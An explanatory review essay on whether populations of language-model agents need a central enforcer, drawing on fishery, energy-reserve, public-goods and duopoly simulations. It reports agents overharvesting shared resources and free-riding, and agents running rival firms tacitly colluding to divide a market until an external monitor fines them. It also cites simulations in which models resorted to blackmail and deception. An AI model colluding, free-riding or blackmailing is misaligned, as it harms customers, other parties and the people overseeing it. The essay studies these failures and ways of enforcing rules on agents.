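# Do Populations of Language Model Agents Need a Central Enforcer to Sustain Cooperation?

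## Social dilemmas and what a central enforcer does

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. For example, each fishing crew on a lake earns more by landing a bigger catch, but if every crew does so, the fish run out. In recent years researchers have placed language model agents in simulated social dilemmas. A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads its situation, chooses actions and keeps a memory across rounds. The experiments bear on whether a population of these agents can keep cooperating on its own or needs a central enforcer, a single party inside or outside the group that can impose penalties members cannot refuse.

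Whether agents need a central enforcer is hardly a question when one owner runs them all, because the owner can give them the same goal and shut down any that misbehave. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this case from systems where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. According to the report, misaligned incentives arise once the agents have different owners.

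Agents with different owners already use the same online stores. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that books flights and buys goods with its user's card details. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cites figures from the security firm HUMAN showing that Muse soon accounted for an average of 72% of daily AI-agent requests. Walmart encourages visits from such agents, but Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse altogether and then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Public offices are under a related strain, because applicants share the staff's time and sending an extra application takes almost no effort. GovAI's *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collects 84 potential cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of surges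 in demand that AI made possible, mostly by making text easier to write.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect this to grow into a vast, unplanned agent economy that is closely tied to the human one. That economy has not arrived yet. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, and they tightly restricted the ones that deal with customers. Most of the evidence about mixed populations therefore comes from simulations.

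### How a simulation runs

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulated fishery that several later experiments adapt. The fishery is part of a platform called GovSim. Five agents share a lake. Each agent runs on its own instance of the same language model (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025).

At the start of each simulated month, the program sends each agent a text prompt. It gives the agent a role (John, a fisherman, who shares the lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke), the rules of the lake, and the goal of optimising income over many months at a thousand dollars a ton. Below that are the agent's dated memories and a question about how many tons, from 0 to 100, it will catch that month. The model reasons in writing and ends with a number. The program waits for all five numbers before acting on any, so no agent sees another's choice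 before making its own. If the agents request more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish unit by unit at random.

Then the agents meet in a group chat, where a "mayor" announces every catch and the agents can bargain, complain or make promises. Afterwards each agent writes notes on the conversation and draws conclusions from them, and its next prompt includes both. The run ends after twelve months, or earlier if the stock collapses. Researchers repeat the simulation several times and report, among other measures, the survival rate, which is the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the final round.

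The model does not change between months. Anything an agent has learned from the others is stored as text in its prompt. A norm here means a shared expectation about how members should behave, whether or not anyone enforces it. In such a group, a norm can exist only in what the model learned in training or in the text that agents carry forward.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different setup, in which seven agents play for 15 rounds without chat. Each agent sees the last five rounds, but the program reshuffles the names every round, so no agent can build a reputation. The prompts also give the agents no goal. The fishery prompt tells each agent to care about its income, so an agent that overfishes may be following its instructions, though perhaps badly. If an agent holds back its tokens without being told what they are for, that inclination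 came from its training.

### Two models of the dilemma

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use a public goods game, in which the program multiplies all contributions to a pot and shares the result equally, whoever contributed. Agent i starts a round with an endowment e and contributes cᵢ of it. With N agents and a multiplier α, its payoff is

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α·Σcⱼ / N, with 1 < α < N.

The first term is what the agent keeps, and the second is its share of the pot. The limits on α create the dilemma. Each token contributed makes the group richer because α is above 1, but the contributor gets back only α/N of a token, which is less than one because α is below N.

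In the example used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven agents in one group each have 20 tokens, and contributions to the pot are multiplied by α = 1.6. If all seven contribute everything, the pot grows from 140 tokens to 224 and each agent receives 32. If none contributes, each keeps its 20. (The paper gives these totals as 52 and 40 because it also counts 20 further tokens that agents in the group with sanctions receive to spend on rewards and penalties.) If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot grows from 120 to 192 and each agent receives about 27.4. The six contributors end with that amount, while the seventh also keeps its 20 tokens and ends with about 47.4. The seventh is a free-rider, meaning an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing.

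So an agent earns about 15 tokens more by free-riding than by contributing, however many others contribute, because each token it contributes returns only 0.23 tokens to it. If one agent contributes and the other six free-ride, the contributor gets about 4.6 tokens and each free-rider gets about 24.6. An agent that cares only about its own score in a single round has no reason to contribute. Repeating the game weakens the incentive to free-ride a little, because an agent can make its next contribution depend on what the others just did.

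The fishery is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone in the group can draw on and that overuse destroys. Its rule is

next stock = min(capacity, 2 × what remains after the harvest).

Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's harvest double, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If each catches 15 tons, the first harvest leaves 25 tons, which double to 50. In the second month the agents try to take 75 tons again and empty the lake, having caught an average of 25 tons each. At 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons over twelve months.

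A single greedy agent does subtler damage. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80. For the lake to return to 100 tons, the group can catch only 30 the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of the 20 it would have caught with restraint, while each of the others catches 16. The group as a whole catches 10 tons less than it would have if everyone had shown restraint.

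Unlike the free-rider in the pot game, this agent bears part of the loss its own greed causes. Piatti and colleagues note that even a purely selfish agent, if it looks far enough ahead, has to weigh today's catch against later ones. A fishery can therefore collapse because agents miscalculate as well as because they are selfish, and a penalty addresses only the selfishness.

### Dilemmas and coordination problems

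Some group failures are pure coordination problems rather than social dilemmas. In a coordination problem, the parties want the same thing and only have to agree on how to do it, such as which side of the road to drive on or which file format to use. Someone may have to announce the convention, but nobody has to punish violations, because once the parties have agreed, nobody gains by deviating.

Agents fail at coordination too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users everyday joint tasks and found worse group outcomes when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. In a group food order, it helped to stop agents from placing the order until they had read their messages. An agent had no obvious gain from ordering with its messages unread, so this looks like a coordination failure, even though the agents had different owners.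 Success at coordination, such as driving on the correct side of the road, doesn't show whether a group would overfish. Only experiments in which agents can gain by not cooperating can show whether cooperation needs an enforcer.

### The four jobs of enforcement

"Enforcement" sounds like one activity, but it bundles several. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe a process with separate roles: a legislator makes and revises the rules, a detector watches for actions that the rules cover, an evaluator decides whether an action breaks a rule and what should follow, and an executor applies the sanction. A sanction is a penalty or reward given in response to how an agent behaved. (Their scheme also has a controller, which checks whether past sanctions worked. Here that counts as part of making the rules.)

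In one of their small examples, an agent called Alice must finish a task within three seconds. If she fails and no emergency excuses her, she owes a fine. Another agent, Bob, then has two seconds to collect it. Even a toy program needs a way to make sure the enforcer acts, so the system's rules call for Bob's removal if he does nothing.

One party can do all four jobs or several can divide them, and the experiments differ in who does what. In the original fishery, the agents negotiate their own catch limits and the mayor monitors them, but nobody can do more than reproach an offender. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents that choose a group with sanctions judge and fine each other, though fining also lowers the punisher's own payoff. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, write the rules themselves and let the agents monitor and report each other. In their simplest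 version, nobody judges the reports, and any report removes the accused agent from the game. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets the agents of a fishery write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote or, in one variant, by the decision of a single "dictator". The laws can limit catches, charge penalties or expel a member, and the simulation enforces them automatically once they pass.

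The possible arrangements run from a bare norm to an outside enforcer, roughly in order of how much power sits in one place.

| Arrangement | Makes the rules | Watches | Judges breaches | Imposes penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare norm | Members, by habit or talk | Members | Members | Nobody |
| Peer sanctioning | Members | Members | Each member for itself | Each member, usually at its own cost |
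| Self-governance by vote | Members, by majority | Members or someone they appoint | Whoever the rules name | Whoever the rules name |
| Contract or mediator | The agents that sign up | A neutral third party | The third party, on agreed terms | The third party |
| One member in charge | That member | That member or its helpers | That member | That member |
| Outside enforcer | An owner, platform or state | The same body | The same body | The same body |

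A contract here is an agreement that sets payments between agents based on what each does. A mediator is a third party that agents may let decide for them, and it follows a plan published in advance. Real arrangements don't always fit neatly into one of the rows. For example, a platform that writes the rules and expels offenders, but relies on its users to report them, is central in two jobs and not in the others. Which jobs are central matters because a party with the power to punish can do little about breaches it never learns of.

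### Penalising a breach or making it impossible

Everything in the table assumes that an agent can break a rule and face the consequences. Designers of multi-agent systems can instead use what they call regimentation. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) defines this as making violation impossible by construction, whereas enforcement detects a violation and sanctions it. In the fishery, a fine for every ton above 10 is enforcement, while a program that rejects any number above 10 is regimentation. Amazon likewise blocked Muse, which had shopped without permission, rather than fining it.

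Where regimentation works, it needs no judge and no fines, but it has limits. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points out that somebody must be able to build the hard constraint, and that a hard constraint allows no exceptions, such as breaking the speed limit in an emergency. With a norm about train tickets, by contrast, a passenger can board without one and is then fined; if the passenger refuses to pay, the guard puts them off the train. According to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, and sometimes it is better to let agents decide for themselves whether to comply.

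Ghoroghi adds a difficulty that applies to shared resources. For example, several tenants' agents might control a building's heating, while a checking system refuses any command that would break a limit. Each approved command leaves less shared capacity for the next agent, so if the system checks requests one at a time, the agents have a reason to submit theirs first. Blocking individual breaches doesn't determine how to divide the capacity, and somebody still has to make that rule.

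### Three views

Supporters of an outside enforcer, drawing on Thomas Hobbes and Garrett Hardin, argue that these payoffs will always tempt agents to defect and that only a power above the group can outweigh that temptation. Supporters of norms and self-governance, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, argue that members can sustain a shared resource without such a power if they can talk, watch each other and apply their own sanctions. A third view is that agents should bind themselves through contracts or a neutral mediator, so that cooperating becomes each agent's best choice and nobody has to rule the group or trust its good will.

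## How agents treat a shared resource when nothing is enforced

Each of the three views rests on a claim about what agents do when nobody can punish them. Piatti and colleagues supplied the first systematic evidence in 2024. They ran their simulation in three settings: the fishery, a pasture where five shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on shared grass, and a river where five factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make. Each pallet pollutes 1% of the water. Grass and clean water double every month up to a limit, as the fish do, so the arithmetic is the same in all three settings. Each model played each setting five times.

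Most groups collapsed almost immediately. The smaller models usually used up the resource in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other. Only five models reached the twelfth month in any run. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3% (8 of 15 runs). The table shows how many runs out of five lasted the full year.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
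| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the averages combine very different results. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run but never sustained the pasture, although the two have the same mathematics. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents only have to track the fish, while the shepherds have to think about both sheep and grass. That explanation fits GPT-4-turbo but not Claude 3 Opus, which did better with the pasture than with the fishery. With five runs in each setting, some of the difference may be noise.

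A group can also survive without managing the resource well. GPT-4o's agents never let the lake's fish stock collapse, but they caught only about 71 tons each over the year, of a possible 120.

Piatti and colleagues then tested what kept the successful groups going by removing the group chat for the four models that had survived more than a tenth of their runs. Overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most of the conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the safe one. Excuses and punishment together made up only about 1% of what they wrote.

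The other change was a prompt based on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Average survival rose by about four months, and GPT-4o now lasted the year in all 15 runs. However, the researchers gave the agents the answer to the moral question by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. In the pollution setting, that amount was 10 widgets per factory owner.

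### What the reproductions changed

Two teams repeated the experiments and published their results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely confirmed that bigger models did better. It also found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, outperformed general models of similar size. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, 2026) disputes the claim that only the largest models succeed, because a reasoning model with just 14 billion parameters sustained the resource.

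Silverio and van Erven and colleagues both re-examined universalization. According to Silverio, most of the improvement came from the number in the prompt rather than the moral principle, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently beat abstract ethical ones. Van Erven and colleagues found that older models gained a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the prompt only implied it.

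This weakens the universalization result as evidence that moral reasoning can substitute for enforcement, because a prompt that states the safe catch already includes a limit that a rule-maker would otherwise have to work out. That limit is easy to calculate for a simulated lake whose fish double every month, but much harder for a real resource whose rate of recovery nobody knows exactly.

### Draining an energy reserve

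A lake with a monthly meeting is a fairly easy test of cooperation. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed the meeting, hid the agents' actions from each other and varied how scarce the resource was. Their four agents each produce and consume electricity. Each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can cut that need by up to 3 kWh. It can store its surplus in its own battery or give some to a shared reserve, which it can draw on at night. It buys any remaining shortfall from the grid at a high price. An agent that stores its whole surplus still lacks 2.75 kWh a night, so the four need 11 kWh from the reserve every round.

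The reserve refills by a different rule from the lake's:

daily inflow = r·S·(1 − S/K)

Here S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity (60 kWh at first) and r is the refill rate. Inflow peaks at r·K/4 when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty or full. The researchers held demand at 11 kWh and changed only r, which gave peak inflows of 13.75, 11, 10 and 9.17 kWh. In the last two conditions, the agents can't meet all their demand indefinitely, but they can still avoid depleting the reserve. With a peak inflow of 9.17 kWh, the group is 1.83 kWh short each round. At the start, the agents could close that gap if each cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour.

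Each agent's goal, as stated in the prompt, is to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no instruction to cooperate and no mention that the run ends after 24 rounds. Groups of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 played each condition ten times.

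All three models kept the reserve healthy when inflow could cover demand, but overdrew it when inflow could not. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the reserve fell below half of its capacity, averaged over the run. The shortfall was 13% to 36% of that level when demand exceeded peak inflow by a tenth, and 39% to 58% when it exceeded peak inflow by a fifth. In the scarcer condition, 29 of the 30 groups practically emptied the reserve. Their requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the peak inflow, almost exactly what they would have drawn if they had switched nothing off. The agents bought over 90% of their expensive grid power in the second half of the run, so those that overdrew paid for it themselves.

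To find out whether this was avoidable, the researchers calculated what two kinds of ideal decision-maker would do. A planner who sets one policy for all four agents preserves the reserve. Agents that care only about their own service may or may not preserve it, depending on a discount factor γ, the weight each round gets relative to the one before. At γ = 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% as much as service now, and even these selfish agents preserve the reserve. At γ = 0.90 it counts for about 35%, and they drain it roughly as badly as the language models did. The paper therefore blames impatience rather than self-interest as such. (The calculation only considers agents that follow the same policy every round, so the match is suggestive at best.)

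Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a coordination failure, meaning that the agents' separate choices produced a harm the group could have avoided. Their term covers more than pure coordination problems, because here an agent can still protect tonight's service at the others' expense. They concede that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, and a failure to coordinate would each produce the same pattern.

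### Three explanations of collapse

Groups may collapse because the agents cannot foresee the effects of their harvest, because they are selfish, or because they misjudge one another. These causes need different remedies.

If agents overharvest because they lack foresight, they need someone to work out the safe limit and announce it, and a fine adds little beyond drawing attention to that limit. Piatti and colleagues favour this explanation. They tested the models separately on four skills, such as calculating the safe harvest, and the models that scored higher also kept the resource alive longer. When asked to choose a harvest on their own, outside the simulation, even the best models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The correlation between test scores and the resource's survival is weak support, because stronger models tend to be better at everything.

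A third reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, covered only the fishery. In its runs with GPT-4o-mini, every agent ended the first month with exactly 20 tons, and the lake was empty. This looks more like a fair division by agents that overlooked the need to leave fish to breed than like greed.

Telling selfish agents the safe limit won't help, because they understand the damage and take the fish anyway. Their incentives have to change, through a fine, a reward or a binding contract. Piatti and colleagues tested a selfish agent by adding it as a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to settle on a norm. The newcomer's prompt in the fishery describes it as wanting only to make money and not caring if the fish run out. Across the three settings, survival fell from 53% to 33%, and the harvest became much less equal. Every fishery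 run still lasted the year, but every pasture run failed. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large first harvest, then cut back after the others talked to it. Talk doesn't make an openly greedy agent give back what it took, but it can evidently restrain the agent, at least where the resource is easy to manage.

Agents that misjudge one another overharvest because each expects the others to do so. Suppose five agents fish a stock of 100 tons. If the other four each take 10 tons a month, an agent that does the same catches 120 tons over the year, while one that takes the remaining 60 tons at once gets nothing more. If the others each take 20 tons in the first month, 20 tons are left, and the agent can take all of it. If it takes 10 instead, the other 10 double to 20, the five agents split those the next month, and it ends up with about 14. An agent therefore gains from holding back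 only when the others do too. Agents that expect overharvesting need assurance that the others will hold back, which a promise, a public record of catches or a contract might provide. An enforcer could provide it too, perhaps without fining anyone very often.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested agents in the three original settings, with a newer Qwen model and no chat. When the prompt told agents to predict the others' moves and respond to them, the resource lasted an average of 32% of the twelve months. They attribute this to agents having a reason to harvest first when they predict that others will harvest. But agents that made no predictions did slightly worse, at about 27%, so prediction can't be the only cause.

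The average rose to 85% when the prompt told agents to work out whether they were competing for the same resource and, if so, to divide it into shares. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part about competition, the agents divided the resource's full capacity instead of the harvest it could sustain, and the average fell to 58%. GPT-4o-mini appears to have made the same mistake on the lake.

A group chat can both spread the safe number and reassure the agents about each other, so its benefit doesn't settle which explanation is right. Both happened when *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* put one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four agents running DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. The GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons in the first month. When another agent suggested 10 tons each, the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed on the condition that everyone else did the same. These groups lasted the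 year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three, the lake was empty before the first meeting. Having a majority of stronger agents did not guarantee success, since groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

Lack of foresight explains much of the early collapse, then, but probably not all of it. The same reproduction rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which agents must clear away trash before it makes the place unlivable. Nearly all the models now succeeded, including several that had emptied the lake within a month or two. Since the mathematics of the two tasks was equivalent, an inability to do the arithmetic can't fully explain why those models failed at fishing. The agents even discussed taking turns, which they had never done as fishermen. The paper suggests that models learned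 from their training text that housemates share chores.

### Whether better models would be enough

If groups collapse mainly because agents lack foresight, better models should make enforcement unnecessary. Some evidence supports this. On the lake, DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 119 of a possible 120 tons each, without sanctions or a hint about the safe limit. The small reasoning model that Silverio tested also succeeded where much larger models had failed two years earlier.

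The energy reserve results are evidence against it. Two of the three models tested there were small versions, so larger ones might have done better, but more reasoning did not reliably help. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort in the scarcest condition, Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, while GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

A more basic objection is that capability helps an agent pursue whatever goal it has. In the fishery, where the goal is long-run income, restraint raises income as long as the others hold back too, so an agent that reasons well has a good chance of finding the safe catch. A one-shot dilemma has no later rounds, so a better reasoner told to maximise its own points is more likely to notice that defecting earns more. Recent models do mostly defect in the one-shot games of CoopEval, a benchmark Tewolde introduces in *A Science of Cooperation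 Infrastructure* to compare ways of supporting cooperation.

This would also explain why reasoning seems to help in one experiment and hurt in another. Reasoning models did better than general ones in the fishery, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found them more inclined to free-ride in the public goods game. An agent that overfishes bears part of the resulting loss, whereas free-riding earns an agent more than contributing does in every round of the public goods game. Even in the fishery, the deterrent would weaken in a group of hundreds, where each agent bears only a small share of the loss it causes.

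Small changes in the payoffs can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in a month, sustained a similar resource for all twelve rounds without communication in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Four of the other five models in the main comparison did the same. But each of the four agents in that game also receives a quarter of whatever the group leaves behind, so an agent that takes a unit loses three-quarters of what it gains. The prompts and harvest limits also differed, so the payoffs may not be the only reason for the different result.

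In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the payoffs and wrote every agent's instructions. When agents have different owners, no single party writes all the instructions. An owner who wants a job done by tonight gives the agent no reason to conserve the resource for next month, and greater capability may only make the agent better at finishing the job.

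## The case for an outside enforcer

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no power above them live in fear of one another, whatever they have promised. Hardin made a similar argument about shared resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Both wrote about people, but their reasoning only requires parties that pursue their own interests, so it also applies to agents with different owners.

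### Why promises and good will are not enough

Hardin imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything he earns from it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his share is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and the others do the same until the pasture is ruined. A herdsman may foresee this and still gain from adding one more animal.

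Hobbes argues that bees and ants can live together without a government partly because their common good does not differ from their private good. A group of agents with one owner and one goal is in much the same position, but agents that work for competing owners are not.

The herdsmen could promise each other to hold back, but Hobbes argues that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He explains in an earlier chapter, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, that whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will keep its own. On the lake, a crew that cuts its catch to honor an agreement leaves more fish for a crew that ignores it. Hobbes thinks two things can hold people to their word, fear of the consequences and pride in not needing to break it, but he considers pride too rare to count on. An owner can supply that pride by training agents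 to be trustworthy, but only in its own agents.

Hobbes argues that the fear of going first is no longer reasonable if a common power can compel both sides. The enforcer therefore provides assurance as well as punishment, which matters for agents that overharvest only because they expect the others to.

Members could also punish cheats themselves, but punishing costs the punisher tokens and benefits everyone. In the public goods game with seven agents, suppose a fine would make a free-rider contribute its 20 tokens in the next round. Those tokens become 32 in the pot, and each agent receives about 4.6. The six cooperators together gain about 27 tokens, but none would pay more than 4.6 for that round's benefit, and each would rather another agent paid. An agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others is a second-order free-rider. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier,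 the most any member would pay drops to about a third of a token.

Language model agents seem to have this problem too. Borah, summarising an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, notes that reasoning models opted out of costly peer punishment. Hobbes would make everyone pay. In his account, people who give a ruler the right to govern also give the ruler the right to raise money for soldiers and to appoint magistrates. Hardin defends compulsory taxes, arguing that voluntary ones "would favor the conscienceless".

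Hobbes and Hardin both conclude that someone must hold a power to punish that members can't refuse, but they differ on how much power is needed. Hobbes wants people to hand all their strength to one man or one assembly. Hardin asks only for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and his examples are parking meters and traffic fines. He also accepts private property as a remedy for resources that can be fenced, such as pasture, but not for air or water.

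The fishery experiments most strongly challenge the claim about promises. Agents there kept many agreements that nobody could enforce, and overuse rose when Piatti and colleagues took away the chat. Hobbes's defenders can answer that each agent in the fishery benefits from restraint as long as the others also hold back, so the agents had little reason to break their word. They can also cite the energy reserve paper, in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would give up nothing by doing so. But a fine may not help agents that fail without temptation, because they differ from Hardin's herdsman, who overuses the pasture for his own gain.

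### Agents that submit to a protector

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language model agents would end up with a ruler as Hobbes described. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, live in a simulated world of food and land. Each starts with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, each agent can farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away.

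An agent can gain authority over another by trying to rob it. If the victim resists, the program picks a winner at random, with slightly better odds for the stronger agent. If the victim concedes, the robber permanently becomes its superior. The superior can take any of the subordinate's food and land, and is supposed to protect it from everyone else in return. If the superior later concedes to another agent, its subordinates also come under that agent's authority.

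In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. This took 21 days in the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail. Across 85 runs, many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before the agents had a common ruler to 4% afterwards. Robberies that the victim resisted fell from 31% to 1%. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and offers to trade from 13% to 23%.

The researchers wrote much of this result into the prompts and rules. The prompts describe the agents as self-centred and free of "any ethical considerations", robbery as a way to gain food and social position, and farming as doing nothing for an agent's position. Hunger can't explain the early robberies, because an agent needs only one unit of food a day and can grow more than that on its own land. Its harvest equals its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so its original 10 units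 of land produce 5 units of food on an average day.

The rules also make a single ruler likely. Submission is permanent, so each time an independent agent concedes, the number of independent agents falls by one. After eight concessions, one agent rules the other eight. A robbed agent is also told in its prompt that conceding makes sense after many defeats by the same robber.

The drop in robbery matters most for enforcement, but it is hard to interpret. Subordinates are not allowed to resist their ruler, which by itself removes some of the violence. According to the prompts, the ruler will punish outsiders who rob its subordinates and members who cheat in a trade. However, the list of actions doesn't include punishment, so a ruler could only punish an offender by robbing it. The agents may have become peaceful because their prompts now described a protected society, whether or not any ruler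 enforced that protection.

The agents did decide for themselves whether to concede, and that depended on technical settings. Agents that could remember only one day took far longer to reach a single ruler or never did. When the researchers restricted the model to its more probable words, the agents only robbed and resisted.

Hobbes distinguishes a commonwealth that people set up by agreement from one that a conqueror acquires by sparing the defeated. The simulation is closer to conquest, although Dai and colleagues call each submission a social contract, so the simulation doesn't show whether agents would choose to appoint an enforcer. A ruler that can take everything may also exploit the group it pacifies.

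### Fines from a published rulebook

Two papers from January 2026 make a more modern case. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that training and written instructions can't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may acquire goals its developers did not intend and ignore rules that get in the way. It cites simulations in which leading models resorted to blackmail and deception while acknowledging that this broke the rules. It adds that agents that behave well individually may still drift into harmful arrangements together. It proposes changing the payoffs from outside so that complying becomes each agent's best choice, whatever its internal workings.

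The same team tested the idea in a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). They used a Cournot duopoly, a standard economic model in which two firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. An agent runs each firm, with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. Both firms can make two products, up to 100 units a round in total. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the reverse costs. The firms can't communicate, but they see up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits.

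The study replicates an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' combined output of it. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Prices settle at about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, each can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more a round, and customers pay about $7 more per unit.

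Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms faced no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, and a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, an enforcer applied a public "governance graph", a file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to a warning, then fines, then suspension. It can return to good standing by changing its behaviour or, after a warning or suspension, by waiting.

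Two programs run the system. The Oracle, which contains no language model, checks the market figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output in step. When the figures cross fixed thresholds, it opens a case. The Controller can then apply only the penalty specified in the graph. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and rise to 75% and then 100%. A suspended firm can't produce for several rounds. Every decision goes into a log that nobody can alter. Apart from suspension, the enforcer leaves production decisions to the firms, so this is enforcement rather than regimentation.

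The threat deters a firm if

p·S ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the profit from colluding minus the profit from competing, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected loss if it does. With a gain of $356 and a first fine of 35% of $1,800, which is $630, the enforcer has to catch a colluding firm a little more than half the time. Once fines take the whole profit, about one time in five is enough.

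The researchers assigned each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms specialised and dominated their products compared with competing firms. They tested three models, each playing against a copy of itself and against each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90. The table gives the mean tier.

| Pairing | No rules | Written ban | Enforcer |
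|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

With the enforcer, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The written ban left it at 44%, which was not a reliable improvement. Under the ban, pairs of Grok agents colluded less, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more.

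*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) traces the design to "electronic institutions", software that enforces rules on agents without relying on how the agents work inside. Builders of such systems mostly asserted that the rules would hold for any agent and seldom tested this. Here the same rulebook brought an improvement in every pairing, which is some evidence for the claim, though the test covered only three companies' models.

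Publishing the penalties did not make the firms comply at once. The enforcer issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs, and every run showed some evidence of collusion. The enforcer had to keep imposing penalties, whereas a ruler in Hobbes's sense is supposed to keep the peace largely through fear.

The enforcer and the written ban also differ in more than penalties. The ban is a fixed text that also urges each firm to maximise its own profit. The enforcer's notices arrive every round, give the firm's current standing and advise it to "diversify across commodities". Some of the improvement may come from this timely, specific advice, much as naming a safe catch helped the fishing agents. Sending the same notices without the fines would separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include that condition.

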